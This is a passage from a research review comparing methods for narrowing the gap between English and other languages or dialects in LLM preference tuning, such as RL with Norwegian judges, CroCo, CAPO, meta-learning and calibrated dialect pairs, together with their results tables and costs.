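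### Training on a model's own answers

Translated answers often keep traces of English wording, and a model trained on them can learn to reproduce those traces. One way to avoid this is to translate only the prompts and have the model write the answers.

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tried this in Norwegian Bokmål, the more widely used of the two written standards of Norwegian. They started from NorMistral 11B, a version of Mistral Nemo with further pretraining on Norwegian, and briefly trained it with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 English examples. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each translated prompt. The judge, which graded them against a human-written English answer, was the chat version of Mistral Nemo, which writes rather clumsy Norwegian.

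For comparison, they trained another copy of NorMistral with SFT on machine-translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers then compared the fluency of the answers to 100 prompts. These are the win rates, with ties counting as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against translated SFT | 67.5% |
| Reinforcement learning against Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
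| Translated SFT against Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

After training, NorMistral was far more fluent than its judge. This makes sense because the judge's own writing never entered the training data. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model can already produce, and NorMistral had learned to write natural Norwegian in pretraining.

To check that this wasn't specific to one judge, Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with seven others. They measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which agreed with the native speakers' consensus in 85.5% of clear cases. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39 to 84 out of 100, while the models trained with them all scored between 92 and 94. However, every judge answered at least 86% of questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test, so the result doesn't extend to a judge that can barely read the language.

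Translating even the small set of 1,000 SFT examples into Norwegian lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0. But the experiment can't show whether the gap to English narrowed, because it didn't measure English answers.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to an answer with CroCo, which builds DPO pairs from a model's own answers. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six languages, had the model write 64 answers to each, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on English preferences. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. They chose this over the lowest-scoring answer because earlier work in English found that models learn more from this contrast.

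They applied this to two multilingual chat models, EuroLLM 9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. Two judge models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral Small, compared the resulting models with the originals on 498 difficult prompts per language. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Language | EuroLLM, Qwen judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | Aya, Qwen judge | Aya, Magistral judge |
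|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.9% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 47.4% |
| Danish | 53.8% | 51.1% | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| Dutch | 58.4% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 53.7% |
| French | 58.3% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| German | 56.8% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Italian | 54.5% | 53.9% | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| Spanish | 57.0% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 54.9% |

For Aya, English did worst under both judges, 5 to 6 points below the average of the other languages. The gap seems to have narrowed, although the margin of error for a single language is about 5 points. For EuroLLM, English gained slightly less than average with Qwen as the judge, but the most of any language with Magistral. Qwen is probably more reliable, since it was about 12 points more accurate on M-RewardBench. Danish, which has the fewest speakers of the seven languages, gained the least in EuroLLM under both judges.

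CroCo hardly changed the gap on tests with right and wrong answers. EuroLLM's average score rose by 0.3 points in English and changed by between −1.3 and +1.2 points in the other languages. SFT on translated answers lowered EuroLLM's scores on the same tests by 3.9 points in English, 8.5 in Danish and 9.9 in Italian. Avoiding translated answers may therefore do more to prevent a gap from widening than to close an existing one.

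Zhang and colleagues argue that the gains depend on the model learning from its own answers. EuroLLM's average change over the seven languages was +0.4 points when they trained it on its own answers and +0.2 when they trained it on Aya's. The difference is small, and Aya is a much smaller model, so its answers were probably worse as well as less familiar. Samuel and colleagues' Norwegian experiment supports the idea better, but the alternative there was machine-translated text, so it doesn't show how well fluent answers by another writer would have worked.

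CroCo also improved EuroLLM's answers in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when the researchers trained on each language separately. These are the most relevant results for lower-resource languages, but the paper gives no English scores for them.

### Learning from few or doubtful pairs

Preference data in smaller languages are scarce, and their labels may be unreliable. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, try to make DPO less sensitive to doubtful pairs. Their loss drops the starting model and adds a ratio of log probabilities:

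$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 2. If the model assigns both answers the same probability, the ratio is 1 and adds 2 inside the brackets. This lowers the pair's weight in the training step from 0.5 to about 0.12, so the loss does reduce the influence of close pairs, as its designers intended.

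They also write that the ratio rises when the preferred answer is clearly more likely. In the printed formula it falls, because log probabilities are negative. If the preferred answer has a log probability of −50 and the rejected one −100, the ratio is 0.5, and if the values are swapped, it is 2. The extra term therefore also reduces the weight of pairs that the model orders wrongly, though by less.

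The training data was 800 machine translations that people had corrected, 100 in each of eight languages. The corrected version is the preferred answer and the raw translation is the rejected one. GPT-4 Turbo rated the models' answers to general questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The averages and gaps below are calculated from the published scores.

| Llama 3.1 8B | English | Average of six other languages | English lead |
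|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.83 | 6.90 | 0.93 |
| After DPO | 8.12 | 6.91 | 1.21 |
| After SimPO | 6.49 | 7.03 | −0.54 |
| After CAPO | 8.08 | 7.29 | 0.79 |

DPO widened the gap and CAPO narrowed it slightly. But Chinese, which rose by 1.07 points, accounts for nearly half of the improvement outside English. Italian rose by 0.59, French by 0.39, Spanish by 0.36 and Japanese by 0.33, while German fell by 0.36. Without Chinese, the non-English languages gained 0.26 on average, almost the same as English, at 0.25. With only 80 prompts per language, differences of this size could easily be noise.

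SimPO, another variant of DPO, eliminated the English lead mainly by making English answers much worse, so the gap alone is a poor measure of success.

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, deal with the scarcity of pairs by preparing a model to learn quickly. Ordinary training on several languages looks for parameters that work well for all of them at once. Meta-learning looks for parameters that work well for a language after one more training step on that language:

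$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\ell)\,;\,\ell\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(\theta;\ell)$ is the DPO loss on preference pairs in language $\ell$, and $\eta$ is the step size. After this preparation, the model trains on the preference pairs available in the target language. With 100 pairs, the method raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines.

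Lin and colleagues also report results for larger numbers of pairs in French, Catalan and Romanian. The table shows how many points meta-learning added to DPO's win rate in each language.

| Model and number of pairs | French | Catalan | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, 4,000 | +10.4 | +10.6 | +15.6 |
| Gemma 3 270M, 40,000 | +21.4 | +11.6 | +12.9 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, 8,000 | +0.3 | +7.3 | +5.4 |
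| BLOOM 7.1B, 40,000 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |

With fewer pairs, meta-learning helped Catalan and Romanian more than French, which has far more text on the web, but with 40,000 pairs, French benefited most in both models. The comparison doesn't include English, so the paper can't show whether the gap to English changed.

Much of the benefit also comes from the extra data in other languages. Ordinary training on the same mix of languages came within 3 points of meta-learning for Gemma at 4,000 pairs, and beat it for BLOOM at 40,000. The choice of preparation languages seemed to matter little. Preparing BLOOM for French with Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi worked about as well as using four Romance languages. This is encouraging for languages with no well-resourced relatives, though French is not a typical low-resource target.

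### Fixing the reward model or targeting the gap

Another approach is to improve the reward model in more languages, as Anugraha and colleagues try to do with mR3. Compared with Qwen3 14B, a model of the same size that wasn't trained as a judge, mR3 14B is 1.1 points more accurate in English and 0.7 points more accurate on M-RewardBench, so English gained at least as much. The gap on this test was also small to begin with, since Qwen3's accuracy was only 1.2 points lower in other languages than in English.

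Developers could also train models to narrow the gap directly. Lee and colleagues describe one such method, MPO, which Zhao, Hu and colleagues published in 2025 to make models safer across languages. It targets the difference between languages in the reward margin, which is the model's implicit score for the better answer minus its score for the worse one.

This approach suits safety because the right response to a dangerous request is much the same in any language. It would be harder to apply to ordinary answers, because a model could separate good Bengali answers from bad ones by the same margin as in English and still write worse Bengali. A method that targets the difference between languages also has to keep English from getting worse, or it could narrow the gap by lowering English quality, as SimPO did.

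### Adding dialect to the preference data

Dialect appears in fewer than 1% of the prompts in OLMo 2 7B's preference data, and it is also rare in what real users write. Kou and colleagues estimate that about 0.12% of the English conversations in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot logs, open with a message containing one of the African American English (AAE) features they checked.

One experiment tested whether adding examples of AAE or Singlish replies would change how models reply. It started from the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B and reran DPO on about 120,000 of the model's usual preference pairs plus a varying number of new ones. In each new pair, a program had rewritten a standard reply in AAE or Singlish, and the rewritten version was preferred. Control runs added the same number of ordinary pairs.

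Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 dialect pairs had no measurable effect. With 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the data, the convergence ratio was within 0.001 of the control. This ratio measures how far replies move towards the user's variety. It counts only dialect features absent from the added pairs, to test whether the model's learning generalised beyond the features in those pairs. With 60,000 pairs, or a third of the data, the ratio rose in all four runs, by 0.023 to 0.090.

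But the model also began to use dialect with people who hadn't used it. Replies to Standard English requests gained between 0.1 and 1.1 dialect features per 100 words. Replies to Singlish speakers contained up to 9.5 times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages, while replies to AAE speakers contained less than half as many. The overuse occurred because the dialect version was preferred in every new pair, so a model could lower its loss by making dialect more likely for everyone.

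*Calibrated accommodation pairs* are meant to prevent this. They use three versions of the same reply: a standard one, one with about as many dialect features as the user's message, and one with features in every sentence. There are three kinds of pair:

| User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Share of new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dialect | matched to the user | standard | half |
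| dialect | matched to the user | dialect in every sentence | a quarter |
| Standard English | standard | dialect in every sentence | a quarter |

Kou and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on these pairs, again as a third of the data, and compared it with the earlier runs on 300 new requests:

| Measure | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio, features not in training | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
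| Dialect features per 100 words, Standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Density of trained features relative to user, Singlish | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Density of trained features relative to user, AAE | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words when asked for Standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The calibrated pairs raised convergence without putting dialect into replies to Standard English users. Convergence also rose by 0.150 for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which were not in the new pairs. Instruction-following scores didn't fall.

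The calibrated pairs' fourfold advantage in convergence over one-sided pairs is misleading, however, because the one-sided pairs came from an older program with a formatting problem. One-sided pairs rebuilt with the newer program raised convergence by 0.201, slightly more than the calibrated pairs did, but they also led to replies with ten times the user's density of Singlish features. The benefit of calibration is that it limits this overuse.

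Each kind of pair seems to matter. Without the pairs that penalise too much dialect, convergence rose to 0.583 above the control, and replies to people who had asked for Standard English contained over seven dialect features per 100 words. Without the Standard English requests, convergence hardly moved. SFT on the matched replies didn't work either, so the model apparently needs examples of what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

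The method is still far from ready for use. It failed three of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues set in advance. Replies to AAE speakers used the trained features only about a sixth as densely as the speakers did, and the model often kept using dialect after being asked for Standard English, which many dialect speakers would find irritating. On Qwen3 8B, a larger model, calibrated pairs raised convergence by only 0.017, just short of the minimum the researchers had set, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154.

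None of this measures whether AAE speakers prefer the new replies, or whether the model understands their questions better. A model that answers in AAE may still solve fewer problems written in AAE.

### What the methods cost

The cheapest methods tend to have the weakest evidence about their effect on gaps. All of the experiments used models much smaller than leading commercial chatbots.

| Method | Main requirements | Largest model tested | Evaluation of answers |
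|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking across languages (Lee and colleagues) | 3,000 translated pairs per language, four answers per training example | 8B | GPT-5, with a reward model as a check |
| Reinforcement learning in Norwegian (Samuel and colleagues) | a base model that writes the language well, a judge that can read it | 11B | native speakers and an automatic scorer |
| CroCo (Zhang and colleagues) | translated prompts, 1.28 million generated answers per language | 9B | two judge models |
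| CAPO (Pokharel and colleagues) | 100 corrected translations per language | 8B | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o |
| Meta-learning (Lin and colleagues) | preference pairs in several other languages | 7.1B | reward models trained on the same kind of data |
| Calibrated pairs (Kou and colleagues) | 60,000 synthetic dialect pairs | 8B | programs that count dialect features |

Translation is hard to avoid, but its risks depend on what developers translate. CRPO trains on translated answers, so it could gradually make a model's Swahili less natural, and GPT-5 or a reward model might not detect this. CroCo and the Norwegian method translate only prompts. Even translating prompts may be unnecessary for some languages. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on its answers to English prompts alone, scores in the other six languages rose by an average of 0.4 points. Training on prompts in each language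 raised them by 0.9 points, but Italian accounted for all of the extra gain.

Relying on automated judges is a bigger problem, because their language biases can make the gap appear to change or hide a real change. In CroCo, switching from one judge to the other reversed English's position in the EuroLLM results. Only Samuel and colleagues had native speakers compare the models' answers, and only for fluency. For Swahili or Bengali, even a few hundred comparisons by native speakers would be more convincing than another set of win rates from an automated judge.

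### What the successes suggest about the causes

Lee and colleagues' comparison is the most informative about causes because it holds the starting model, translations and labels fixed and changes only how training uses them. In Mistral, that change raised the Swahili win rate from 27.3% to 52.0%. A poor base model or bad labels therefore can't by themselves explain the harm DPO did. The training method is another source of gaps, separate from the reward model, the base model and the raters.

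The base model limits what a better method can achieve. With the same ranking method and data, Llama 3 had a win rate of 62.2% in Swahili and Llama 2 had one of 43.7%. In Norwegian, NorMistral had most of its advantage over Mistral Nemo even when trained on translated answers, winning 87.5% of their comparisons. Its extra Norwegian pretraining is the most likely reason, though the two models also differ in post-training. For a language the model writes badly, more pretraining text in that language may therefore help more than any change to preference tuning.

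Reward models seem to matter less in languages they can read. Models learned to write fluent Norwegian from judge models whose own Norwegian was clumsy, and a reward model trained on English preferences improved answers in Danish, Dutch and other European languages. Reward models may still matter more in languages they can barely read. None of the experiments compared ratings from different groups of people, so they provide little evidence about human raters.

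For dialect, the evidence suggests changing the preference data. OLMo models could already write AAE on request, and adding preference pairs that rewarded it changed one model's default behaviour. But this required dialect pairs to make up a third of the training data. Either the ordinary pairs push the model strongly towards Standard English, or a model this small needs many examples to learn when dialect is appropriate. Repeating the experiment with fewer ordinary pairs and the same number of dialect pairs would help distinguish these explanations.
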